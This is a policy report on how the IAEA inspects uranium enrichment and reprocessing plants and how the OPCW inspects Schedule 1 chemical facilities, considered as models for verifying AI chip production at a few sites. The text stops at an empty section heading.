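# Uranium enrichment plants and chemical Schedule 1 facilities as models for verifying AI chip production

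## What does it mean to verify an agreement at a few sites?

Few-site verification means checking an agreement mainly at the small number of places where the controlled item must be made. If nobody can produce a dangerous product without using one of a handful of plants, inspectors can watch those plants closely and the rest of the industry more lightly. Two international bodies already work partly this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes and pays special attention to the plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which confines most production of the deadliest chemicals to one small plant per state. Some proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would apply the same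 idea to the factories that make advanced AI chips.

A missile factory is the simplest example of verifying an agreement at a few sites. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, opens its comparison of inspection regimes with this case. As long as Votkinsk was the only place that built the missiles, the Americans did not have to search the whole Soviet Union for new ones, but watching its gate could not show them whether there was a second factory elsewhere.

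The comparison extends to AI chips because the most advanced ones also come from few places. A fab makes processors on silicon wafers, and advanced packaging then joins them with memory chips into finished AI chips. Inspectors at these plants could in principle count chips as they leave, which may be easier than looking for them later in data centres around the world. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. That objection applies more to the chemical model than to the nuclear one, since an enrichment plant can also produce uranium for both power stations and bombs. The comparison between the regimes and chip production depends on inspection intensity (how often and how closely inspectors must watch each plant), cost, and evasion risk (the chance that a state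 secretly removes the item from a watched plant or makes it in a hidden one).

### Enrichment and reprocessing

Mined uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in a long series of centrifuges. Power stations typically need fuel of about 4 percent. Uranium below 20 percent counts as low-enriched, which specialists consider unsuitable for weapons, and uranium at 20 percent or above counts as highly enriched. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes two ways a state could misuse a civilian enrichment plant. It could secretly make highly enriched uranium there and remove it, or it could remove low-enriched uranium and enrich it further at another plant that no inspector visits.

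Reprocessing can supply plutonium for a bomb. Uranium fuel that has been used in a reactor contains some plutonium, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant breaks up the used fuel and chemically separates the plutonium so that the operator can put it into new reactor fuel. A weapon-maker can use the same separated plutonium directly.

These steps matter so much because the material is the hardest part of a bomb to get. Bunn (2021) noted in *Perspectives on proliferation-resistance (and terror-resistance)*, a briefing to a committee of the US National Academies, that producing the material took more than 90 percent of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. He argued that most states could make at least a crude weapon if they had enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. An ordinary power reactor poses a more modest risk because its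 fresh fuel is usually not enriched enough for a weapon, and a state cannot use the plutonium in the spent fuel without a reprocessing plant.

At the end of 2023, according to the IAEA's annual report, plutonium still inside irradiated fuel and reactor cores made up nearly four-fifths of all the nuclear material under the agency's inspection, measured in bomb-sized amounts. Separated plutonium outside reactor cores made up about 5 percent, and highly enriched uranium less than 0.1 percent. Most of the inspected material would therefore have to go through at least one difficult industrial step, at an enrichment or reprocessing plant, before it could be used in a weapon.

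### The inspectorates and their terms

The IAEA was founded in 1957, and its authority to inspect comes mainly from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Every NPT member state without nuclear weapons agrees to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities (IAEA, 2022). Safeguards are the IAEA's measures for verifying that states do not use nuclear material and plants for weapons. The IAEA applied them for 190 states in 2024. It has about 2,500 staff in total, whose work also covers subjects such as cancer care and reactor safety, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

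The OPCW is much smaller, with roughly 100 inspectors according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. States declare their relevant chemical activities each year, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. The organisation also investigates alleged chemical attacks and can inspect any site at short notice if another state requests it, which is called a challenge inspection. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a model United Nations conference, describes these tasks. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers warfare agents such as sarin and close precursors with little or no peaceful use.

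Nuclear inspectors judge losses of material against the significant quantity (SQ), the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Their timeliness goal is how quickly they aim to detect a loss of that size. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, Kuperman and colleagues give the goal as one month after an abrupt removal, or one year after the start of a gradual one. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for natural uranium, because a state would have to do more work to make a weapon from them. Shorter goals require more frequent inspections, so plants that handle separated plutonium or could make highly enriched uranium have the heaviest inspection burden.

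Diversion is the secret removal of controlled material or products from a declared site, meaning one the state has reported to the inspectorate. An undeclared site is one the state has hidden from inspectors. For example, the IAEA's annual report for 2024 repeats the agency's assessment that a building at Dair Alzour in Syria was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Inspectors may also lack access to a declared site. Iran has declared a fourth enrichment facility near Isfahan, but Shafaq News reports that Iran has never let inspectors in and that the IAEA does not know the plant's precise location or whether it is operating.

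Bunn observes that no state has ever built a bomb with material from a safeguarded facility. This may mean that safeguards deter diversion, but it may equally mean that states that wanted a bomb built separate plants for it. Bunn notes that most weapons programmes did use dedicated military facilities, often with technology and expertise from the civilian sector.

In a breakout, a state openly or quickly turns its declared plants to weapons production before others can respond. Inspectors cannot physically prevent this, but they can provide warning, so analysts express the danger as an estimate of how soon a state could have enough material for a weapon. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a research group in Washington, published such estimates for Iran for more than fifteen years. It left them out in September 2025, after military attacks had destroyed or disabled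 almost 22,000 centrifuges.

The IAEA measures inspection effort in person-days of inspection (PDIs). One PDI is one inspector with access to a facility on one day, for up to eight hours, so two inspectors who spend three days at a plant use six PDIs. The IAEA also publishes a broader figure, days in the field, which can include days when an inspector is abroad but not inside a plant. It reported 14,777 days in the field in 2024.

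### How many sites there are

The latest breakdown by plant type used here comes from the IAEA's report for 2023, which groups the facilities under safeguards by the legal agreement under which they are inspected.

| Under IAEA safeguards in 2023 | Comprehensive agreements | Item-specific agreements (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Voluntary offers by nuclear-weapon states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
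| Enrichment plants | 17 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Reprocessing plants | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| All nuclear facilities | 688 | 26 | 10 | 724 |

Enrichment and reprocessing plants thus made up 31 of 724 facilities, or about 4 percent. The IAEA also monitors material at many smaller locations, such as those that hold little nuclear material. With these included, the total number of facilities and locations was 1,367 in 2023 and 1,388 in 2024.

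Kuperman and colleagues counted 18 civilian enrichment plants and five commercial reprocessing plants operating in 2012. Comparing these figures with the IAEA's table cannot establish a trend, because the 2012 figures cover working civilian or commercial plants anywhere in the world, including nuclear-armed states, while the table covers plants under safeguards and does not separate them by size or commercial purpose. The apparent doubling of reprocessing plants may only reflect this difference in coverage.

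The 2023 figure for enrichment also predates the attacks of June 2025, which put Iran's three enrichment sites out of operation. Iran has a comprehensive agreement, so its plants belong in the first column. Fewer than 20 of the listed plants may now be running. Iran must still allow inspections despite the damage. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

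Not all of the world's plants are under inspection. The NPT does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept comprehensive safeguards. They volunteer some facilities, and the IAEA selects from these. In 2024 it applied safeguards at ten facilities across all five states, according to a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). The 2021 list included an enrichment plant in China and both an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant in France, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Russia, which enriches uranium on an industrial scale, had only a storage facility on the list.

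India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept inspection only of particular items. The table shows no enrichment or reprocessing plant under their agreements, although Bunn describes India using a reprocessing plant for the explosive it tested in 1974. North Korea admits no inspectors. The nuclear regime therefore inspects sensitive plants mainly in states that have promised not to build weapons, and it has never had to verify a production limit at every such plant in the world.

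The chemical convention draws no such line between states. In October 2025, 24 states had declared Schedule 1 facilities, according to OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). Of these, 21 had filed their plans for 2026 on time, including China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as well as Austria and Singapore. The number of facilities may be somewhat higher than 24, because the convention allows certain others besides the main one. Inspectors must also cover more than Schedule 1, and 41 states declared activities or facilities for 2025 under one or more of the three schedules (OPCW, 2025).

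### Why the sites are few

Cost and technical difficulty are much of the reason there are few enrichment and reprocessing plants. Iran's programme had almost 22,000 installed centrifuges at three sites, and a reprocessing plant must handle fuel so radioactive that people cannot work near it unprotected. A country with a few reactors has little commercial reason to build such plants if it can buy its fuel abroad, so Bunn lists assured fuel supply among the ways to keep them from spreading.

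Governments have also worked to keep the number of sites down. Bunn notes that nuclear export controls focus overwhelmingly on technology for producing and processing plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The NPT bars members from supplying equipment specially designed for this work to a state without nuclear weapons unless the resulting material comes under safeguards. Under pressure from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea dropped secret weapons programmes based on reprocessing.

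None of these barriers is permanent. A. Q. Khan, who worked on Pakistan's bomb, stole centrifuge designs from the European company Urenco, and his network later passed the technology to Iran. India kept its programme going through three decades of nuclear sanctions. Export controls can slow a capable state and make its purchases easier to notice, but they may not stop it once it has the expertise.

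Schedule 1 facilities, unlike enrichment plants, are few because states agreed to limit them. The convention caps each state's holdings at one tonne and directs most production to a single small-scale facility (SSSF). Production doesn't require equipment as scarce as a centrifuge plant, and a country with a competent chemical industry could equip a second site for far less than a second enrichment plant would cost. The small number of declared facilities is therefore weaker evidence that no others exist than it would be for enrichment plants.

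## How do inspectors check a uranium enrichment plant?

Uranium passes through a centrifuge plant as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when heated. It arrives in large steel cylinders, which workers connect to feed stations. The gas flows through cascades, which are groups of centrifuges linked by pipes, and comes out as enriched product and depleted leftovers called tails. Workers collect both in cylinders at withdrawal stations. Inspectors can count and measure cylinders in the storage areas without learning much about the technology. The cascade halls are harder to inspect because companies and governments treat the equipment as secret.

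In the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), a guide for plant designers, the agency sets out three violations that inspectors must be able to detect:

- The state removes some of the uranium it has declared.
- It brings in uranium that inspectors do not know about, enriches it to the plant's normal level and takes the product away.
- It enriches uranium above the declared maximum, in the worst case to highly enriched uranium.

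Highly enriched uranium is the most urgent case, and inspectors aim to detect its loss within one month. For natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium, they aim to detect the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 within a year (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*). At 5 percent enrichment, that amount is contained in 1.5 tonnes of uranium.

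No single measure covers all three violations equally well. Most of the intervals in this table come from Durst and colleagues (2009).

| Measure | What it mainly catches | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Design verification | Changes to the plant that would allow undeclared production | Monthly or quarterly checks during busy construction, then at least yearly |
| Annual inventory | Removal of declared uranium | Up to a year |
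| Interim inspections | Removal of declared uranium, and some signs of undeclared production | About a month if scheduled monthly, or two to four months between short-notice visits |
| Cylinder checks | Removal hidden by false weights or enrichment levels | During the inspection, or later if a laboratory must analyse a sample |
| Seals and cameras | Tampering with cylinders that inspectors have already checked | When inspectors next examine them |
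| Unannounced visits to the cascade hall | Undeclared feed or product, and enrichment above the declared level | Four to 14 visits a year |
| Swipe samples | Enrichment above the declared level | Days or weeks after sampling |
| Online enrichment monitors | Enrichment above the declared level | Almost at once, if the instrument can send an alert |

### Design checks and the annual inventory

Inspection begins before the plant is built. Under a 1992 decision by the IAEA's Board of Governors, a state must provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build. The operator later completes a questionnaire on the plant's capacity, its layout, the route the uranium takes and how the plant accounts for it. Inspectors compare these answers with the real building, sometimes starting before the builders pour the concrete.

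Inspectors look for anything that could support undeclared production, such as a pipe leading out of the cascade area or an extra place to connect a cylinder. In newer plants, they use a laser scanner to make a detailed three-dimensional record of the pipework. Durst and colleagues advise designers to label and colour-code the pipes, keep them in view and avoid hidden basements next to the cascade halls. These precautions make later changes easier to notice. But a design check only shows how the plant looked on the day of the visit, so inspectors repeat it throughout the plant's life.

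The annual inventory is closer to a financial audit. The operator starts with the amount of uranium in the plant at the beginning of the period, adds what has arrived and subtracts what has left. Inspectors then check whether the plant holds that amount. The difference between the recorded amount and the amount found is called material unaccounted for (MUF). At a large plant, this inventory can take ten inspectors five working days.

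Some material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal at an enrichment plant. The plant is a bulk facility, which means it handles loose material that must be measured, and every measurement has some error. Uranium also sticks to the insides of pipes and collects in the traps that catch stray gas. An item facility avoids most of this uncertainty because it handles discrete objects that inspectors can count. An enrichment plant can come close to being an item facility because its centrifuges contain little uranium at any one time. Inspectors can treat a cylinder of uranium as a single item once they have checked and sealed it, as the IAEA (1985) explained in *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*.

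Stopping a large plant for the inventory would be too expensive, so inspectors usually work while it runs. They may watch workers replace the cylinders connected to the process with ones already verified, so that the removed cylinders can be measured. If the material unaccounted for (MUF), or its running total over several periods, approaches 75 kg of uranium-235, inspectors may remeasure cylinders and search the equipment for residues. If the gap persists, the IAEA can declare an anomaly and report it to the Board of Governors.

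The inventory detects the removal of declared uranium well but the use of undeclared uranium poorly, because the declared accounts can still balance if the operator records neither the extra feed nor the extra product. Inspectors therefore also need to look for unrecorded activity.

### Checks between inventories

Inspectors carry out interim inspections between annual inventories, either every month on a schedule or at short notice three to six times a year. They aim to have every cylinder that enters or leaves the plant available for checking, and to verify a random sample of at least 20 percent of the flow.

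Random selection works best against a large or repeated violation. If inspectors checked one cylinder in five and always recognised a false one, a state that falsified a single cylinder would have a 20 percent chance of being caught. If it falsified ten, the chance would rise to about 89 percent. Real measurements are less reliable, so the true chances would be lower.

The IAEA can make short-notice visits more useful with an electronic "mailbox", a record whose entries the operator cannot later change. The operator enters each cylinder's details within about a day of filling or disconnecting it, then keeps the cylinder on site for an agreed period. Inspectors may arrive during that period and choose any cylinder, so the operator must commit to its figures before it knows which cylinders they will check. According to the IAEA's 2019 guide, this approach can meet the same verification requirements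 with fewer inspection days.

Inspectors confirm each cylinder's identity, weigh it and use a gamma-ray detector to estimate the enrichment of the uranium inside. They measure the thickness of the steel with ultrasound because it affects the detector's result. For some cylinders they also send a sample to a laboratory, which is slower but more accurate. A state might replace missing product with natural uranium or an inert substance, but these checks would reveal the wrong enrichment or weight. It might also borrow cylinders from another plant to fill a gap, so the IAEA may inspect several plants at the same time.

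The operator's scales are often more precise than the inspectors' equipment. Durst and colleagues put the error of the IAEA's portable scale at 1 to 5 percent of the total weight, compared with about 0.01 percent for an operator's accounting scale. Inspectors can use the operator's scale without having to trust its calibration if they first test it with reference weights that they keep under seal at the plant.

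Inspectors seal cylinders to avoid measuring the same ones repeatedly. They usually fit metal seals over the valve at one end of a cylinder and the drain plug at the other, and they replace hundreds of seals during the annual inventory. An intact seal indicates that nobody has opened the cylinder since the last check. If someone damages the seal, even by accident, inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier measurement.

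Cameras have a smaller role. Inspectors often set them up temporarily during the annual inventory to watch cylinders move to and from the feed and withdrawal stations. Operators and governments generally did not allow cameras in cascade halls when Durst and colleagues wrote their guide. Inspectors can use seals and cameras to detect tampering with known material, but not to rule out a feed point they have never seen.

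### Swipes and enrichment monitors

Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth to pick up tiny particles of uranium, and a laboratory measures the particles' enrichment. The IAEA has used these swipe samples since 1996 to look for enrichment above the declared level inside cascade halls. A single particle smaller than a speck of dust can be enough, but the analysis takes days or weeks, according to an article on nuclear inspections republished by Georgia Tech. Swipes are less helpful if a state secretly makes extra uranium at the declared enrichment level, because the particles would look the same as those from declared production.

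An enrichment monitor measures the gas itself. By 2009 the IAEA had a portable monitor that inspectors carried into the cascade hall and a fixed one that stayed on a pipe. The fixed monitor showed only whether highly enriched uranium was present. It did not suit every plant, partly because some pipes were too narrow, and the British plant at Capenhurst removed its monitor. In 2019 Capenhurst was still waiting for a replacement.

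A newer device, the online enrichment monitor, measures the actual enrichment level. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) describes how it works. A detector outside the pipe measures gamma rays from uranium-235. After a correction for uranium stuck to the pipe wall, this measurement gives the amount of uranium-235 in the gas. Pressure and temperature readings show how much uranium hexafluoride gas the pipe contains. Dividing the amount of uranium-235 by the total amount of uranium gives the enrichment.

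The monitor can therefore detect a rise in enrichment while the gas is flowing, whereas a swipe requires an inspector to visit and a laboratory to analyse the sample. The monitor alone cannot measure how much uranium has passed through the pipe. To detect extra production at the normal enrichment level, inspectors must combine its readings with measurements of gas flow or changes in cylinder weight.

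### The Hexapartite compromise

Inspectors could do much of this work outside the cascade hall, but they could not be confident from there that the plant was making only low-enriched uranium. They needed to go inside to see whether anyone had rearranged the pipes or added places to feed and withdraw gas. Operators feared that letting them in would reveal the centrifuges' design, such as the rotors and bearings, or their operating conditions. A competitor could profit from this information, and another state could use it to build an enrichment plant.

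The dispute delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade. The IAEA already had established procedures for many other facilities, but only broad outlines of an approach to enrichment plants. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology joined the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* summarizes the project, based on the project's own text. After two and a half years of study, the participants chose limited-frequency unannounced access to the cascade halls as the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants in NPT member states.

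Although the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment programme, they found it difficult to agree on a common position during the first year of the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, reconstructs their negotiations from released government documents. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would go against their positions and make a separate inspection agreement for the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. Walker accepts that the partnership may have slowed progress at Almelo, but argues that its value for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, together with the access rules that eventually emerged, outweighed the delay.

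The project considered keeping inspectors out of the halls and having them use seals and surveillance to monitor everything that crossed the halls' boundaries. The IAEA's 1985 booklet describes this alternative as complex, costly and intrusive. Inspectors could answer the main question more directly with a short visit inside, as long as the operator could not restore altered pipework before they arrived.

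Under the compromise, inspectors can enter a cascade hall within two hours of notifying the authorities. That should give the operator enough time to protect sensitive equipment but not to reverse a major change to the plant. In 1985 the IAEA expected four to 12 such visits a year, depending on the design of the plant, and Durst and colleagues later gave a range of four to 14. The IAEA based the frequency on how long a state would need to change the plant and then produce one significant quantity (SQ) of highly enriched uranium.

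Once inside, inspectors compare the pipes with reference photographs, look for undeclared feed or withdrawal equipment and measure the enrichment of the gas. They may also take swipe samples. The agreed rules allow gas samples from the cascade hall, but operators seldom permit them. Some countries do not allow unannounced visits at night, at weekends or on holidays. This leaves predictable periods without access, but a state that needed more than a few days could not be sure of avoiding an inspection.

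*Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, a conference paper, records that the participants reached their conclusion on 4 February 1983. They also concluded that the rules should apply equally to all countries with the technology, so that no operator would have to accept more exposure than its competitors. In January 1985 the IAEA was still negotiating how to apply the rules and had no practical experience of the new visits.

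### What operators may hide

The Hexapartite rules are an early form of managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Inspectors can work within these limits because, as Durst and colleagues stress, the IAEA does not need to verify the internal details of the rotors, bearings or housings. A closed casing can hide these parts while leaving the surrounding pipes visible.

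Other arrangements protect information that inspectors do need. The reference photographs and sensitive drawings usually stay at the plant in a secure container, which both the IAEA and the national authorities seal so that neither can open it without the other noticing. Inspectors may follow a fixed route through the hall, and the operator can cover instrument displays that would reveal operating conditions.

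The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and broader access, extends these arrangements beyond the cascade hall. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can normally enter any other place there within two hours, while other visits require 24 hours' notice. An operator that wants to limit access must tell the IAEA in advance what it needs to protect and why. The operator must still give inspectors enough access, or another means of checking, to establish that no undeclared activity is taking place. If it hides too much, inspectors may return for another visit under clearer terms, or the matter may go to the Board of Governors.

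Brazil tested this compromise in 2004 at its Resende enrichment plant. Inspectors found large parts of the plant hidden behind walls and coverings, which Brazil said protected proprietary information. Later that year, Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement that allowed the inspectors to visit, though Kuperman and colleagues do not report its exact terms. They point out that Brazil had given up its pursuit of nuclear weapons and was an active member of the international community, so refusing full access is not necessarily a sign of cheating.

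A screen that protects commercial secrets could also hide an undeclared pipe. In its 2019 guide, the IAEA accepts curtains or covers only if keeping inspectors out of a particular location would not protect the information adequately. It also advises designers to separate secret activities from the areas that inspectors need to see. A new plant can include this separation from the start, but an existing one may need costly changes or a long negotiation over what inspectors can see.

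### Why visits may be too slow

The Hexapartite participants designed their system for plants smaller than some that exist today. Engineers measure a plant's capacity in separative work, the effort needed to divide uranium into a more enriched part and a less enriched part. The IAEA's 1985 sample inspection schedule, with up to 12 unannounced visits a year, covered plants with a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. Goldston and colleagues at Princeton University examined a reference plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes a year, which could supply fuel for about 30 large power reactors.

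In one calculation, a plant has eight units, each with a capacity of 500 tonnes, and the operator reconfigures one of them to make weapons-grade uranium. Using low-enriched uranium from ten days of earlier production and from the units still operating normally, the plant could produce 17 significant quantities (SQ) a month, or about 425 kg of uranium-235 in weapons-grade material. Enriching natural uranium to 5 percent takes about three-quarters of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade. The amount of enriched uranium stored at the plant therefore matters almost as much as the number of centrifuges.

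These figures describe a simplified plant, and Goldston and colleagues caution that their scenarios give only a qualitative sense of the timing problem. The monthly rate also leaves out the time needed to change the plant and reach steady operation, although they think this could perhaps take only days. Even if the true rate were several times lower, a month-long violation would still produce more than the one SQ that inspectors aim to detect in that time.

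Unannounced visits cannot guarantee detection so quickly. If inspectors made 12 visits at random times over a year, the chance that a particular month had none would be more than one in three. Inspectors could visit more often, but this would take more staff and disrupt the plant more. In 2019, the IAEA recognised that some plants could convert low-enriched uranium to highly enriched uranium faster than it had previously assumed.

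Unattended instruments are attractive because they keep measuring between inspectors' visits. Goldston and colleagues discuss a proposal to fit 24 online enrichment monitors, one on each of the feed, product and tails pipes of all eight units. Electronic scales under the cylinders would measure how much uranium entered and left each unit. Automated stations would identify and measure cylinders before they left the plant. With these instruments, inspectors could track the plant's uranium accounts almost continuously and visit when something looked wrong.

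The scales are a weak point because the operator would share control of them. The Princeton researchers therefore recommend adding flow meters under IAEA seal to give inspectors their own measurement of how much gas was moving. They also suggest cameras with software that can report a change in the pipework without sending a picture. Each instrument might transmit only whether it was working and whether a person needed to investigate, perhaps every six hours. The operator would reveal far less this way than by sending the IAEA the full data.

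False alarms could make such a system unworkable. If 24 monitors at one plant each reported every six hours, the IAEA would receive about 35,000 reports a year. If one in a thousand were a false alarm, there would be about 35 false alarms a year, more than twice the highest normal number of unannounced visits. Ordinary maintenance can also cause unusual readings. Goldston and colleagues therefore call for extraordinarily low false-alarm rates and want inspectors to compare several independent signals before they demand entry.

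After an alarm, inspectors could use their right to enter the cascade hall at two hours' notice, and a refusal would be a serious warning. If the state did not resolve the problem quickly, the IAEA's Director General could call a meeting of the Board of Governors within hours. The instruments could also benefit operators, who might be able to ship product without waiting for an inspector to check each cylinder.

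The IAEA has adopted this approach gradually. In January 2016, it announced a new enrichment monitor to check Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear agreement. The automated cylinder stations were still in development then, and in 2019 the agency described similar equipment as something researchers had investigated. By 2025, according to the Georgia Tech article, inspectors were using online enrichment monitors as well as cameras, seals, swipes, unannounced visits and checks of the accounts. However, an unattended monitor works only while the state leaves it in place, and in 2025 Iran removed monitoring devices, including cameras, from its centrifuge halls.

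## Why does a reprocessing plant need near-continuous inspection?

A reprocessing plant separates weapons-usable plutonium every day that it runs normally, whereas an enrichment plant that makes only power-station fuel never holds uranium suitable for a bomb. A state could misuse a reprocessing plant by keeping back some of the product, without rearranging any pipes.

The next steps towards a weapon are also quick. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium compounds into finished weapon parts in one to three weeks. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) argued that the agency's timeliness goal of one month is too long to catch a state before it has made the parts, and too short for diplomatic pressure to stop it. Inspectors at reprocessing plants have therefore tended to work around the clock, and have needed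 to watch the process as well as check the accounts.

### How the accounts work

Workers chop up the spent fuel and dissolve it in acid, which leaves behind pieces of the metal tubes that held it, called hulls. The solution flows into a vessel called the input accountability tank. The operator measures the solution's volume there, and a laboratory measures how much plutonium a sample contains. These measurements give the first accurate figure for the plutonium, because the amount recorded when the fuel left the reactor is only a calculation. Specialists call the gap between the two figures the shipper-receiver difference. The plant then separates the plutonium from the uranium and the waste, producing a plutonium solution or, at some sites, a powder of mixed uranium and plutonium oxides (MOX), from which another plant can make new fuel.

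Reprocessing plants use material accountancy, the same method as the annual inventory at an enrichment plant. Suppose a plant starts a month with 200 kg of plutonium, takes in 700 kg and sends out 650 kg as product and measured waste. According to its records, 250 kg should remain. If the operator measures only 244 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg.

Nobody can tell from the MUF alone what caused it. Plutonium powder sticks inside the equipment, as uranium does (this is called hold-up). Some plutonium leaves in hulls and sludge that are hard to measure, and staff make mistakes. Theft or diversion would produce the same kind of gap. Kuperman and colleagues point out that some gaps keep growing until workers dismantle the equipment and clean it out. Inspectors who raise the alarm before then may well be wrong, but they may miss their deadline if they wait.

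The likely size of the measurement error grows with the amount of material processed. Some errors are random and partly cancel out over many measurements. Others are systematic. A gauge that reads 1 percent low on one batch will read 1 percent low on the next thousand, so the unrecorded amount grows with each batch. Facilities that handle discrete items, such as fuel assemblies or silicon wafers, do not have this problem.

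*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a history published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes three plants of very different sizes. The table uses the same 1 percent uncertainty for each plant and an assumed plutonium content of about 1 percent in the spent fuel.

| Plant | Spent fuel a year | Plutonium a year | 1 percent uncertainty | In significant quantities (SQ) |
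|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, Germany | 30 tonnes | 300 kg | 3 kg | 0.4 |
| Tokai, Japan | 100 tonnes | 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 1.25 |
| Rokkasho, Japan | 800 tonnes | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 10 |

The Rokkasho calculation comes from *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* by Johnson (2009), who had previously headed the IAEA's safeguards project for the plant. Better instruments would not change the result much. If they reduced the uncertainty to 0.7 percent, it would still be 56 kg, or seven SQ.

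### The smallest loss inspectors could detect

The 80 kg figure is the standard error, a measure of how far results typically stray from the true value. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is about three times that size. Inspectors set an alarm level high enough that measurement error alone seldom reaches it. If they accept false alarms 5 percent of the time, this level is about 1.65 standard errors. A real loss of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error would push the result below the alarm level in the other half. To be caught 95 percent of the time, the loss must be larger by another 1.65 standard errors, or about 3.3 in total.

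For a plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, Kuperman and colleagues put this smallest detectable loss at 246 kg, or more than 30 SQ. That figure corresponds to a standard error of about 75 kg, slightly below Johnson's round 80 kg, and to an alarm level of about 123 kg. On the same assumptions, the loss of a single SQ of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if nothing were missing. An annual balance would therefore be almost no help in detecting the theft of one bomb's worth of plutonium.

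An advisory group to the IAEA recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of one SQ, with false alarms below 5 percent. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not achieve this and adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency lowered the standard to fit its safeguards. But a more sensitive alarm would not solve the problem, because it would go off more often without cause. Each false alarm interrupts the plant, and after many of them operators may start to ignore the system or switch it off.

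Cochran assumed that a state could hide removals within the normal gap in a reprocessing plant's accounts, which he took to be 0.5 to 1 percent of the material passing through. He concluded that a state could take one SQ (8 kg) from a large plant in about a month, or from a plant a tenth of the size in about a year. The one-month estimate depends on the upper end of his range. At 0.5 percent, removing 8 kg from the large plant would take nearly two and a half months.

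Balancing a plant's plutonium accounts more often helps detect a sudden theft. At full capacity, about 150 kg of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in an average week. If measuring this flow were the only source of error, a 1 percent uncertainty would make the smallest reliably detectable weekly loss about 5 kg, which is less than one SQ. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in 1990 that weekly checks could in principle detect the abrupt removal of one SQ. But a patient state could take 150 grams a week, far below the weekly alarm level, and have about 8 kg after a year. Weekly checks are also hard to carry out. A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including the time to clean out the equipment, so a plant that did one every week would hardly ever run.

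### What inspectors added

Ehinger and Johnson write that specialists always knew the available measurements were not sensitive enough to detect the loss of one SQ at a commercial-scale plant. Inspectors therefore added other ways to check that the plant was operating as its owner had declared. They developed these methods over four decades, often in response to gaps in what they could observe at an earlier plant.

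The first IAEA inspection of a reprocessing plant took place in 1969 at West Valley in New York. Inspectors stayed near the plant while it processed two batches of fuel, but mostly they watched the operator take measurements and copied the readings. West Valley worked in short campaigns. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) explains that the pauses between campaigns let staff run down or wash out the equipment, which made it easier to measure what was left. Later plants were designed to run continuously for much of the year, so inspectors lost these pauses.

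The Karlsruhe plant was small but ran continuously from 1971 to 1990, with inspectors on duty or on call at all hours. At Tokai, which opened in the late 1970s, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of three shifts whenever the plant was operating and sent more inspectors for a monthly inventory. The shifts alone required three person-days of inspection (PDIs) for every day of operation.

People on site noticed things that were not explained in the accounts. At Karlsruhe, inspectors learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them. The filters removed tiny pieces of undissolved fuel, so nobody measured the plutonium in them. Specialists thought this contributed to the shipper-receiver difference. The pieces later passed into the waste, where they also added to the MUF.

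### Watching the tanks

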